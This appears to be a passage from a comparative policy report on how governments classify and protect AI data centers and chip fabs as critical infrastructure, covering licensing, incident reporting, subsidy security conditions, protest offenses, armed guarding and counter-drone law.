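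Singapore's energy license would cover the campus under every arrangement. It mainly requires the operator to meet energy efficiency standards, but it also gives the state some knowledge and control. The operator must report within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5% of its shares or votes, and IMDA can refuse a license that might threaten national security. IMDA may also attach any conditions it chooses, which in principle could include security measures.

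Australia is now considering its own capacity test in *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C). The proposed standards would exclude sites with a grid connection below 30 MW, set basic requirements from 30 to 100 MW and impose much heavier ones above that, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). The requirements cover energy, water, local communities and jobs. Separately, developers authorized to train leading AI models in Australia might have to meet minimum security and safety expectations, such as reporting AI incidents. If that proposal becomes law, the foreign developer's campus could face security expectations because of the work done there, even though the 2018 act would not cover it.

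### Objections about cost and competitiveness

All the members of Singapore's Parliament who debated the bill supported it, but several worried that it would drive investment to neighboring countries. Sharael Taha, from the ruling party, asked what compliance would cost per megawatt, especially at existing data centers, and how that compared with costs at regional competitors, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. Edward Chia, from the same party, argued that high standards could attract companies with critical work, because they would value resilient buildings and predictable rules.

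Tan agreed with Chia, saying that Singapore did not compete on cheap land or electricity and that a recent call for new data center capacity had drawn more than 20 applications. CNA's account of his reply gives no cost per megawatt, and a firm figure is hardly possible until IMDA settles the detailed requirements. The applications show strong demand for scarce sites in Singapore, but they are weaker evidence on the cost of the new rules because the government awarded the capacity in August, before it introduced the bill.

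The energy rules are likely to be hardest to meet in older buildings. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, a data center's total power use divided by the power its computers use. Singapore required a ratio of 1.3 for projects chosen in 2023 and 1.25 for those chosen in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. It has not yet set the ratio for existing sites. Two members asked whether the government would help pay for upgrades or otherwise support them. Tan acknowledged the difficulty and promised to work with operators that needed more time.

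MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) summarizes 25 responses. Some respondents said that six months was too short to work out whether they needed a license and rearrange their contracts. The ministry replied that the six-month limit was only for license applications, and that it would consult separately on how long companies would have to meet the requirements. Other respondents asked it to accept international security certificates instead of demanding new audits, and it agreed to do so where possible.

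Colocation companies also didn't want responsibility for machines they don't control, and the ministry agreed that the rules would not cover customers' own equipment. This is fair to the colocation companies, but it leaves much the same gap as in the EU, because a developer that only rents space may have no legal duty to secure its model weights.

The ministry refused to raise the 5% threshold for reporting ownership changes. Respondents had argued that a passive investment fund with a stake that size has no influence over how a data center runs. The ministry answered that Singapore uses the same figure for banks, telecoms and power companies, and offered simpler reporting for deals that don't change control. Filing a report costs little compared with the price of a stake in a data center, and a series of small purchases could otherwise go unnoticed.

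In Australia, the debate over cost has been about small operators and the act's complexity. In an independent review that reached Parliament in March 2026, Jill Slay found that the law was too complex, weakly enforced and overlapped other regulation. She still supported the tougher risk program rules, but warned that specialists were in short supply and that smaller companies needed help. The government accepted all six recommendations in principle and began consulting on a wider rewrite in July.

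## How chip fabs are classified

Neither Australia's act nor Singapore's new law has a category for chip fabs, although Singapore has several fabs. Most critical infrastructure rules protect services whose loss people notice within minutes or hours, such as electricity, payments and hospital records. If a fab shuts down, its customers, who are often in another country, notice the shortage months later, so officials looking for an interrupted service may not find one.

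The omission is odd because the idea of critical infrastructure started with factories. The Congressional Research Service traces it to American and British strategists between the world wars, who thought that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war with relatively few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners had persistent trouble finding the few plants whose loss would cripple the Axis economy, and Axis industry often coped with the damage. Critical plants are easier to identify in leading-edge chipmaking because only a handful of factories can do it.

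### How two lost weeks become eleven

Suppose that chips take 13 weeks to pass through a fab, then four more weeks for packaging, testing and delivery, and that customers hold four weeks of stock. An accident stops the fab for two weeks and ruins everything on the production line. Customers have enough chips for the first eight weeks, because chips that had already left the fab keep arriving for four weeks and the stock lasts another four. The fab restarts in week 2, but its first new chips come off the line in week 15 and reach customers in week 19, so the shortage lasts 11 weeks.

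When a fab loses all its unfinished wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes chips), the shortage lasts as long as the stoppage plus the production time, minus the time customers' stock lasts. Packaging time doesn't change the length, because it delays the start and the end of the shortage equally. If the unfinished wafers survive, production time no longer counts, so four weeks of stock would more than cover a two-week stoppage. The figures are invented and the example assumes steady demand, but it shows why days offline are a poor measure of harm at a fab. A regulator would do better to measure how much unfinished work was lost.

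Early reporting is also more useful at a fab than at a data center. A cloud region's customers already know about an outage by the time the operator reports it, but a fab's customers would have eight weeks to look for other chips if they were warned.

Much of the harm from losing a fab falls on other countries, but official definitions of critical infrastructure count harm at home, and a government can regulate only the fabs on its own territory. A country with many fabs therefore has good reason to call them critical, because its own economy depends on them. Countries that only buy the chips have the same need but no authority over the fabs.

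### The European Union

The annex to the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), has no entry for chips or other electronics. It does cover makers of medicines, large-scale food producers, and makers of medical devices that become critical in a public health emergency. Distance from the public explains the omission of chips better than the delay before a shortage is felt. The loss of a fab affects a hospital only through a server maker or an equipment supplier. Delay alone can't be the reason, because a medicine shortage also reaches patients only after wholesalers and pharmacies have used up their stock. The European Commission must report by June 17, 2029 on how the directive is working, including whether to change the annex.

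Chipmakers come under NIS2, the EU's cyber security law (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). It lists "manufacture of computer, electronic and optical products" among its "other critical sectors", and the EU's statistical code for that industry includes chips. Companies in these sectors are normally "important" entities, however large they are. A chipmaker with 30,000 employees is therefore in a less strict class than a data center company with 300, which is an "essential" entity.

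A national government can move a chipmaker into the stricter class if a disruption could create a significant systemic risk, or if the company has special importance for its own sector or for others that depend on it. A leading-edge fab would fit either description. The company would then face closer inspection and higher fines. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine in national law would have to be at least €600 million, up from €420 million.

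NIS2 would treat the copying of a fab's production recipes as an incident. It also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems, but how much of a fab that includes is less clear. Computers run much of the machinery, so a lawyer could argue that NIS2 covers the whole clean room, the dust-free hall where production takes place. The tanks, pipes and water plant outside it are harder to include, except for their electronic controls. CER would cover all of these if chipmaking were in its annex.

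### The United States and the United Kingdom

The American definition of critical infrastructure can include fabs because it covers harm to national economic security. After 2009, officials judged nominations to the classified list of top assets by four kinds of consequence: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and effects on national security. A leading-edge fab could plausibly meet the economic or national security criterion, but because the list is classified, outsiders can't know whether any fab is on it.

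Fabs do not clearly belong to any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA describes the critical manufacturing sector as metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment, but the government's industrial statistics put chips in a separate group, computer and electronic products. Information technology is the better fit because, according to Mondaq, that sector's 2016 plan counts hardware production among its critical functions. Chip companies also belong to the IT-ISAC. The industrial statistics classify companies that build chipmaking machines under machinery, so a fab and its most important supplier could belong to different sectors.

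The split has little practical effect for now. CISA leads both sectors, and belonging to either one brings no general duty to protect a site. Under the proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents, a large chipmaker would have to report in either sector, so the classification would matter only for small chip companies.

Chipmaking is not one of the UK's critical national infrastructure sectors. A plant that supplies the armed forces could be included in the defence sector if the lead department decided that its loss would be serious enough. In September 2024, the same month that data centers gained critical infrastructure status, the Ministry of Defence bought a small chip factory in County Durham whose products go into military equipment. Ownership gives a government more control than any designation does, but a leading-edge fab would cost far more to buy.

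### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and treats the parks where it makes them as critical infrastructure. Cabinet guidance lists "high-tech parks" as one of eight critical infrastructure fields, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cyber Security Defense of Critical Infrastructure*. The best known are the science parks, state-run estates where chipmakers share power, water and waste treatment. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists nine fields, adding food and describing the parks as "science parks and industrial parks".

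Taiwan's definitions of critical infrastructure suit fabs unusually well. The official wording reported by the Taipei Times (2024) includes "manufacturing systems" and lists economic recession among the harms it considers. An earlier version, reported by the Taipei Times (2021), covered facilities whose loss or reduced performance would severely affect national security or economic activity. Reduced performance matters at a fab because a contaminated production line can keep running while producing mostly defective chips.

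Officials make a designation by identifying a critical field, then a critical service within it, then the information systems the service depends on, and finally the organization that runs them. The authority in charge of the industry makes the designation, and the cabinet approves it. For the science parks, that authority is the National Science and Technology Council, which oversees their administrations. The government notifies the organization in writing but doesn't publish its name. In 2020 officials refused to say who was on the list, although the Taipei Times (2020) reported that it would include the Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan science parks.

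When a park is on the list, the designated provider may be its administration, which is responsible for the shared utilities. A chipmaker inside the park has a provider's duties only if it received its own notice. Private manufacturers can be designated too, and local media believed in 2021 that the petrochemicals group Formosa Plastics was probably included. Because designations are secret, a foreign customer can't find out whether the fab it depends on has any legal duty.

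Designated providers must have a cyber security plan and be audited by their industry's authority. The digital ministry also picks some providers for in-person audits each year. Providers must report a cyber incident within one hour of learning of it, compared with 24 hours for a first report in the EU. The authority then has two hours to confirm the severity of the most serious incidents and eight hours for the others.

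A provider that fails to report can be fined between NT$300,000 and NT$5 million (under US$200,000), and fined again if it doesn't improve. In 2025, TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, took in more than the maximum fine in an average minute, so the fine can hardly influence it. A government order probably would, because TSMC depends on the government for land, water and power.

These duties concern cyber security. Physical protection falls mainly to ministries. The cabinet has told them to list the critical facilities they oversee, protect those facilities against every kind of disaster, and review the measures regularly.

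### South Korea

South Korea has a broader category for physical protection, called "important national facilities". Its United Defense Act defines these as places whose capture, destruction or paralysis by an enemy would seriously affect national security and people's lives. The definition includes major industrial facilities, so a chip plant can qualify. The defence minister designates the facilities after consulting other agencies, including the intelligence service. The owner must then prepare and carry out a protection plan, with support from the police and the military. No official public list shows whether the big plants of Samsung and SK hynix, the country's two main chipmakers, are designated.

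A newer law regulates buildings indirectly, through the technology kept in them. Under the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), which covers "national high-tech strategic industries", the government can designate strategic technologies, and it has designated several in chipmaking. A company that holds one must prevent leaks by measures such as setting up protected zones, controlling entry and checking what people carry in and out, and it needs government approval to export the technology. These duties apply wherever the company keeps the technology, so they can cover a research office as well as a fab.

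A South Korean bill would also make chipmaking an "essential public service" under labor law. Opposition lawmaker Cho Eun-hee introduced it in June 2026 (Yang, *Opposition lawmaker introduces bill to classify semiconductor industry as essential public service*, 2026). Unions in such services, which include railways and hospitals, must keep a minimum level of work going during a strike. The bill would cover producing and shipping chips and operating the supporting infrastructure. The argument for the bill is that chipmaking is the country's top export industry. That is a weaker reason than the one for hospitals, where a stoppage endangers patients, and the bill would reduce workers' bargaining power to protect revenue as much as safety.

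Most of the recent law is about building fabs faster. The Special Act on Semiconductors, which took effect on August 11, 2026, lets national and local governments pay up to 100% of the cost of building infrastructure for new fabs (Song, *The Special Act on Semiconductors Took Effect Today*, 2026). In July, the government had promised chip companies "the highest level of regulatory exceptions" (Financial News, *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones*, 2026). It planned to pass a law on "mega-zones" and revise the Special Act by the end of the year to support projects it expects to attract about 957 trillion won of private investment. Neither announcement links the money to protecting the sites.

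South Korea's Defense Semiconductor Act, due to take effect in December 2026, is the country's first law devoted to developing, producing and buying chips for military systems, according to *Key Issues for the Defense Industry* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Yulchon. In July the defence ministry was still consulting on the detailed rules.

### Japan

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers infrastructure and chips in separate parts. The infrastructure part lets ministers name companies that must submit plans to the government before installing important equipment or hiring an outside firm to maintain it. When this screening began in May 2024, it covered 14 industries, including electricity, railways, telecoms and banking, but not chipmaking.

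Chips fall under the act's part on supply. The government declared them a "specified critical product" in December 2022, so companies can receive subsidies for production plans approved by the economy ministry. In return, a company typically commits to keep producing in Japan for at least ten years and to raise output when chips are scarce. The ministry has also moved to require measures against technology leaks. These conditions apply only to companies that take the subsidies, and neither part of the act sets rules for protecting fab buildings.

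The table shows how one leading-edge fab would be classed in each place.

| Place | Is the fab critical infrastructure? | Who decides | Main duty of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not under CER; "other critical sector" under NIS2 | EU law; a national government can move it to the stricter class | Manage cyber risks and report significant incidents |
| United States | Probably, but its sector is unclear | CISA, which leads both possible sectors | None yet; incident reports once the federal rule takes effect |
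| United Kingdom | No, unless it matters enough to defence | The lead department | None from CNI status |
| Taiwan | Its science park is; the fab itself may be | The industry's authority, with cabinet approval | If notified, a security plan, audits and one-hour reports |
| South Korea | It can be an important national facility | The defence minister | If designated, its own protection plan |
| Japan | No; its chips are a critical product | The economy ministry, for subsidies | Only what it accepts in return for money |

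### Security as a condition of subsidy

Most governments take an approach to chips similar to Japan's. They want fabs on their territory, and a company that can choose between several countries won't welcome heavy new duties, though it may accept them as part of a bargain.

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and attached security conditions, most of which concern China. Recipients may not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China or another "country of concern" for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules limit expansion to 5% of a plant's capacity, or 10% for plants that make older types of chip. Recipients also may not share sensitive technology with certain foreign organizations through research or licensing. Applicants had to show they could manage security risks in their supply chains, including risks to confidential information.

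The department can demand the whole award back from a company that breaks the main conditions. TSMC's award for its Arizona fabs was worth up to $6.6 billion, far more than Taiwan's maximum fine for hiding an incident. However, subsidy terms bind only companies that take the money, and a government can renegotiate them. In August 2025 the US government converted Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company, and gave up its rights to reclaim money it had already paid and to share in profits from the funded projects.

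The EU passed its own Chips Act in 2023, and in June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, known as Chips Act 2.0. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is not yet law, would create a designation that companies apply for, called "European semiconductor technology initiative". It would be open to projects that are the first of their kind in the EU, whether or not they receive public money. Designated projects would get their permits within 12 months and the highest national priority that planning law allows.

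The security conditions are mostly about secrets and foreign control:

- An applicant must have policies and technical measures to protect trade secrets and stop leaks of sensitive technology.
- A fab that makes chips for other companies must separate design from manufacturing, so that one customer's plans don't reach another.
- The company must give an assurance that no foreign government can force it to break its obligations to the EU.
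- A European company, or one from an approved partner country, must own and control the project.

Under the last condition, owners can come from any country that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, including the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not China. A second status, "strategic project", has stricter rules. Participants must normally be EU entities, and others can join only under security conditions.

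These conditions don't cover fences, flood defences or staff checks. According to the preamble, governments that pay for such projects "should consider" setting requirements on security and confidentiality, so each could ask for little. The proposal would therefore protect a fab's recipes better than CER does, but do little to protect the fab itself from sabotage or fire.

### Priority orders in a crisis

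The most demanding duty in the Commission's proposal applies in a chip crisis, when the Commission could order a recognized fab to put certain customers first, at a fair price, and fine it for refusing. The order would override the fab's other contracts and shield it from claims by customers whose deliveries were late as a result. The Commission couldn't order something the fab is technically unable to make, or impose an unreasonable economic burden on it. A fab that lost its status for failing the requirements would keep this duty for the full period originally set, so a company couldn't escape it by letting its status lapse.

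Under the proposal, only companies in "critical sectors" and their suppliers could benefit from priority, and only if other steps, such as using their stockpiles, had not been enough. The critical sectors are those in the CER annex plus defence and security. Chipmaking is not among them, so the proposal treats fabs as suppliers to critical sectors. A cloud company could ask for priority because digital infrastructure is on the list. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centers probably couldn't, because those data centers fall outside the annex.

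The Council, which represents national governments, would have to declare the crisis first. It could do so only if shortages were preventing the supply or repair of essential products for critical sectors, so a shortage of AI training chips alone would probably not qualify. Priority orders would also be slow, since a fab that started on one the day it arrived would deliver the chips 17 weeks later, based on the production times used earlier. A declared crisis can last 12 months before it needs renewal, so priority orders would help in a long shortage but do almost nothing in a short one.

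Governments would also keep a list of "key market actors", companies whose reliable operation is essential to Europe's chip supply. This is the closest the EU has come to naming chipmakers as critical in their own right. The preamble links the list to monitoring and contains little about new duties for the listed companies.

### Protected technologies and investment screening

Taiwan and South Korea also keep lists of technologies that companies may not freely share. Taiwan's list of core technologies, published in December 2023, includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometers and below. The rules protect this knowledge wherever it is, and some apply to the people who have it.

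Governments use investment screening to control who owns a fab. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, to sell most of its stake in a fab in Newport, Wales, on national security grounds. An American company later bought the plant. The order didn't designate the plant as critical infrastructure or require the new owner to protect it better.

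In the autumn of 2025, Dutch ministers feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner would move the company's technology and production out of Europe, so they used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to gain a veto over its decisions. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. Within weeks, European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. No fab had been damaged, and the chips were cheap and simple. The episode suggests that customers who hold little stock can suffer within weeks rather than months. It also shows the risk of using ownership powers on a company that does part of its production in a country that may retaliate.

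### Suppliers of machines, gases and power

A rule covering every supplier a fab depends on would cover much of the chemical and engineering industries, so it should cover only suppliers whose loss would stop a fab before it could find a replacement. Power companies clearly meet this test, because a fab can't store much electricity, and the CER annex already lists them. Existing law divides gases in a way that makes little sense for chipmaking. CER covers companies that produce hydrogen, but its gas entry means natural gas, so a supplier of the nitrogen or neon that fabs use has only the lighter duties that NIS2 places on chemical manufacturers. Suppliers of a gas that few companies make, and that fabs can stock for only a few weeks, should have the same duties as hydrogen producers. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto wafers. If a factory that makes them burned down, the machines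 already installed would keep working as long as spare parts and engineers were available, and the main harm would be to new fabs and expansion. The designs of these machines are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, so it makes more sense to protect them through technology lists and investment screening than through a duty to keep a service running. Taiwan's technology list already covers the key gases, chemicals and equipment for advanced chipmaking as well as the process itself.

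## What protection the state provides

Designating a fab or data center as critical infrastructure mostly determines what its owner must do. The state's protection of the site depends on other laws, which legislators generally wrote for power stations, military bases or airports. These laws provide for intelligence and advice, armed guards, special criminal offenses, limits on drones, and priority when power is restored after a blackout. A site can have one kind of protection without the others, and most commercial data centers receive only advice.

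### Intelligence and advice

MI5 advises companies under the Security Service Act 1989, which gives it the job of protecting national security. CISA provides free services under the Homeland Security Act, which directs it to give technical help to infrastructure owners who ask for it.

American data centers have lately heard more from the FBI than from CISA. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (April 2026) reported that the FBI had increased its outreach to owners about physical and digital threats, and that data center members of the IT-ISAC regularly met with the bureau's field office in Northern Virginia. CISA had gone largely silent during the government shutdown. The Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security requirements for data centers.

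Government advice helps most against human threats, whether from inside or outside. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a professional association for the industry, more than half of data center professionals named these threats as the biggest security risk. An owner can act on a warning that someone has been photographing a site or approaching its contractors. Advice helps much less against a military attack. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers could do very little about a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

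### Prohibited places in Britain

British law makes it a crime to approach, enter or photograph some sites in certain circumstances. The *National Security Act 2023* calls these sites prohibited places and creates two main offenses.

The more serious offense applies to anyone who enters, approaches or inspects a prohibited place, or sends a drone near it, for a purpose they know or ought to know is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the UK. Inspecting includes taking photographs and looking at photographs that someone else took. The offense also applies to people outside the UK, and the maximum sentence is 14 years.

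The lesser offense requires no harmful purpose. A person commits it by entering or photographing the place, or flying a drone over it, without permission, if they know or ought to know that they lack it. In Scotland the maximum sentence is six months. Police can also order people to leave a prohibited place or the area next to it if the officers reasonably believe this is necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests.

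A private data center can become a prohibited place in two ways. The first is automatic and depends on how the building is used. The act covers any building, whoever owns it, that is used to invent, develop, produce, operate or store weapons or "other equipment or capabilities" of the UK's armed forces or a foreign country's, or for related research. A data center where a company trains a targeting model for the army would probably qualify, as would a fab that makes chips for military radar. A "building" includes any part of one, so a single hall in a colocation data center could be a prohibited place on its own.

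The second way is by regulation. A secretary of state can designate any land or building if they reasonably consider it necessary to protect the country's safety or interests. They must consider the site's purpose, the information it holds or processes, and the technology there. These factors fit AI sites well because a minister could designate a training campus for the model weights it stores or the chips it houses, even if the public would never notice an outage. A minister can also designate a whole category, such as data centers above a certain size.

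Critical national infrastructure status triggers neither route. The act counts plans for keeping essential services going in wartime as a defence purpose only on land in which the Crown has an interest, so that clause does not help a commercial data center that would keep payments running during a war.

Ministers have used the power to designate civil nuclear sites, including some still under construction, and ships that carry nuclear material. *The National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* added one site.

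Police already apply the automatic route to private companies. According to the Scottish Activist Legal Project's *National Security Act 2023 Guide* (2026), signs reading "Prohibited place" appeared at arms factories, and police handed out leaflets quoting the act at demonstrations. In 2025, two activists locked themselves to a van to block the entrance to a factory in Edinburgh owned by the defence company Leonardo. Police arrested them for breach of the peace, then charged them in custody with the lesser prohibited place offense. Both received fiscal fines of £250, which Scottish prosecutors can offer instead of taking a case to court. As a result, no judge ruled on whether police and prosecutors had interpreted the act correctly.

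The main benefit of prohibited place status to a site owner is that police can intervene early, for example against someone studying the fences. Elsewhere in England, ordinary trespass is generally not a crime, and photographing a building from the road is usually legal. The status doesn't come with guards, and it won't deter an attacker who operates from abroad or doesn't mind being caught.

### Infrastructure offenses and the right to protest

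Another British law protects the operation of infrastructure rather than the secrecy of a place. Section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* makes it a crime in England and Wales to interfere with "key national infrastructure", either on purpose or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of 12 months. The original list covers transport, oil, gas, electricity generation and newspaper printing, but not data centers or fabs. A protester who blocks a data center's gate therefore doesn't commit this offense, even though the government calls data centers critical national infrastructure.

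Ministers could change that without a new act, by adding to the list through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. On February 12, 2026, they added the life sciences sector, including animal testing sites, according to the law firm Bates Wells, which advises campaigners against the change. The High Court has since given the charity Animal Aid permission to challenge the regulations, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*. Permission means only that the challenge is arguable.

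The act defines interference as preventing the infrastructure from being used "to any extent" for any of its intended purposes, including by significant delay. Bates Wells is therefore wrong to complain that the law doesn't define the term. Campaigners say the offense is too vague, but the main problem is the breadth of this definition. A group that held up one delivery of cooling equipment for an afternoon might meet it. Workers in a trade dispute have a defense, while residents protesting about noise or water use would have to convince a court that they had a reasonable excuse.

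In the US, the comparable laws are state laws. Oklahoma passed an influential one in 2017, after protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, and more than a dozen states have since passed similar laws. In Oklahoma, trespassing at a critical infrastructure facility can bring six months in jail, and damaging one can bring ten years. An organization that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much. The law lists refineries, power plants, water works, telephone switching centers and other facilities, but not data centers or chip fabs. A data center there might get some protection if it has a substation on its land, because the list includes substations.

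Other definitions are open-ended. Georgia's domestic terrorism law covers public or private facilities and systems, "physical or virtual", that provide services for the public's benefit, such as finance and communications. A colocation data center serving banks would fit even though the law doesn't name data centers, but a campus for training AI models might not. Someone who disables a covered facility and causes major economic loss can face up to 35 years in prison if the aim was to intimidate the public or coerce the government. Georgia prosecutors have charged dozens of opponents of a police training center near Atlanta under the law.

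Civil liberties groups argue that such laws punish people more for where they protest than for the harm they do. Human Rights Watch's *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests, Including Some Against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2026) warned that the British life sciences amendment could criminalize even small, peaceful gatherings outside offices. It also argued that economic inconvenience doesn't justify sweeping bans, and that European human rights law accepts that peaceful assemblies cause some disruption. In the US, opponents make a similar First Amendment argument and add that states already had laws against trespass and vandalism. Large fines for organizations may also discourage groups from supporting a lawful protest, because they could be fined if one participant climbs a fence.

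Data centers are a hard case because many of their opponents are neighbors with ordinary complaints about electricity, water and land. The opinion article in Police1, written from a police perspective, argues that residents have every right to oppose a project and that police shouldn't treat their opposition as a security threat just because the site is sensitive.

A government has a legitimate interest in stopping someone from cutting the power to a building that holds hospital records. An offense limited to intentional damage or serious danger would serve that interest. Extending an offense that also covers brief delays to data centers would mostly affect people protesting at the gate.

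### Armed guards and the nuclear comparison

Nuclear power stations are an example of full state protection. Britain has a specialist armed police force for them, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which the nuclear companies pay for. According to the UK government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet*, the force had more than 1,300 officers at ten licensed sites in 2023, supported by 300 other staff.

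The force has an average of 130 officers per nuclear site. If each works 40 of the week's 168 hours, about 31 are on duty at any time, or fewer after allowing for leave and training. Guarding 20 data centers to the same standard would take 2,600 officers, twice the whole force. The expense makes sense at a nuclear site, where a successful attacker could endanger people for miles around. An attack on a data center can do serious harm through lost services or stolen secrets, but it would not put the neighbors in comparable danger.

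Armed police could guard a data center under the Energy Act 2023, which lets the Civil Nuclear Constabulary work outside the nuclear industry in the interests of national security. A secretary of state must approve the work and be satisfied that nuclear sites remain properly protected. The government expected five of the six nuclear power stations then operating to close within a decade, so the new work was partly a way of keeping trained officers until new stations opened. Offshore Technology's *UK increases energy infrastructure security measures amid climate protests* reported that the energy secretary had urged the force to protect large gas terminals. An AI campus given the same protection would have to compete with those terminals for officers.

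In late 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence set up a Homeland Joint Command, which oversees more than 19,000 military and civilian staff, including the Ministry of Defence Police, according to Defence24's *The UK is strengthening the defence of its own territory*. Its new operations center in Aldershot will coordinate the protection of military sites and support the security of critical infrastructure. MI5 held closed briefings for infrastructure operators shortly before the launch. The command directly protects military bases, but Defence24 mentions no plan to station troops at commercial sites.

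In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owners of nuclear plants to provide their own armed guards, with at least ten armed responders available at all times, and tests the guards with mock attacks. Owners pay for the guards. Some of the people Bloomberg Government interviewed thought data centers might need to move closer to nuclear levels of security. The American model would be easier to copy because it requires a regulator rather than a new police force, but no agency currently has the power to set such rules for data centers.

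### Police and troops at Asian fabs

Taiwan stations national police in its science parks, so chipmakers there don't depend only on local police. The officers belong to the Second Special Police Corps, which also protects state-owned companies. They protect the park, while the companies hire guards for their own buildings.

South Korea leaves the guarding of its "important national facilities" mainly to their owners, whose guards may carry firearms under rules for special security staff. Local police and military commanders must prepare plans to support them. The United Defense Act sets several levels of emergency for an attack, and the military takes command at the higher ones.

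Taiwan and South Korea both rehearse protecting critical infrastructure. Taiwan did so in its main annual military drill, Han Kuang, which ran for ten days in July 2025 and mobilized about 22,000 reservists. The cabinet's homeland security office also organizes drills for infrastructure operators. South Korea holds government drills alongside Ulchi Freedom Shield, its August exercises with American forces, and these have included simulated drone and terrorist attacks on important facilities.

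These exercises mostly test whether guards, police and soldiers can work together, so they give little indication of how a fab would fare in a war. Soldiers can keep saboteurs out of a clean room, but a fab also stops if a distant power line fails or a missile damages one sensitive machine. Governments have good reason not to publish the weaknesses that drills reveal, so customers abroad can't judge how well the fabs they rely on are protected.

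### Who may stop a drone in the United States

An American data center owner can't legally shoot down a drone over its own land, because federal law treats drones as aircraft and destroying an aircraft is a felony. Jamming a drone's radio link generally breaks communications law. Owners can watch for drones with cameras and radar, but equipment that intercepts a drone's signals may violate wiretapping law.

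Until the end of 2025, local police also lacked authority to act against drones. Only certain federal bodies, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the FBI and the Secret Service, had it, according to the trade site DroneXL (2025). State and local agencies risked breaking the law if they tried to jam or intercept a drone (JD Supra, *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power to Block Drone Risks*).

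President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense act, according to The Droning Company's *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law* (2025). The SAFER SKIES Act now lets state and local police take the steps "necessary to mitigate a credible threat" from a drone to people, large public events, prisons or critical infrastructure, as quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026). In extreme cases, they may destroy the drone. Officers first need federal training and may use only equipment that the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security have approved. The defense act also made a second violation of national defense airspace a felony.

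On July 1, 2026, the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule on how police can use the new counter-drone authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, took related action the next day. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that FCC officials departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming and may have exceeded their delegated authority. The dispute matters to data centers because many are near homes and offices where phones also use the airwaves.

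The SAFER SKIES Act gave private owners no counter-drone authority. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* suggests that a reporting requirement in the act might eventually lead to direct authority for companies such as utilities. For now, a data center's best option is to plan with a local force trained and equipped to counter drones.

A trained officer ten minutes away will often arrive too late to stop a drone attack, because a drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers a mile in one minute. The officer might still catch someone who flies over the site every evening to photograph it. Letting guards act against drones would avoid the delay, but thousands of private employees would then decide whether a drone is hostile or belongs to a surveyor, and a falling drone or a jammed signal could harm the neighbors. A more cautious step would be to let certified police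 officers work at the largest sites at the owner's expense.

### Restricted airspace over fixed sites

Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to let owners of infrastructure apply for drone restrictions over their sites. The agency missed its original deadline of January 2017 and two later ones, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FAA proposed a rule on May 6, 2026, and took comments until July 6. Owners can't apply until the agency issues a final rule.

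The proposal has two levels of airspace restriction. A standard restriction would normally cover the airspace above the owner's property up to 400 feet, but certain approved operators could enter after notifying the site. A special restriction, for sites facing credible threats, would exclude everyone without explicit permission from the FAA and the federal agency sponsoring the restriction. The FAA expects more than 9,000 applications over five years, or about 35 a week.

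According to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, sites in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology and critical manufacturing, would be eligible to request drone flight restrictions. A data center or fab would still have to meet its sector's criteria and show that a drone attack or collision could have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the whole country, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). A cloud region could easily show this. A training campus would probably struggle to, unless the FAA accepted that losing a leading AI developer's computers would harm national security.

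A flight restriction would make flying a drone over the site illegal, with possible fines, criminal charges and loss of the pilot's license. It wouldn't physically stop a drone or give the site's owner any power to detect or disable one. The owner could report a drone to police, who could find the pilot using Remote ID, the identifying signal that most drones must broadcast, but an attacker would switch that signal off. Hobbyists and careless photographers would mostly stay away, so the remaining drones would be more suspicious.

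In Britain, flying a drone over a prohibited place without permission is an offense. Separate regulations restrict flying around nuclear sites.

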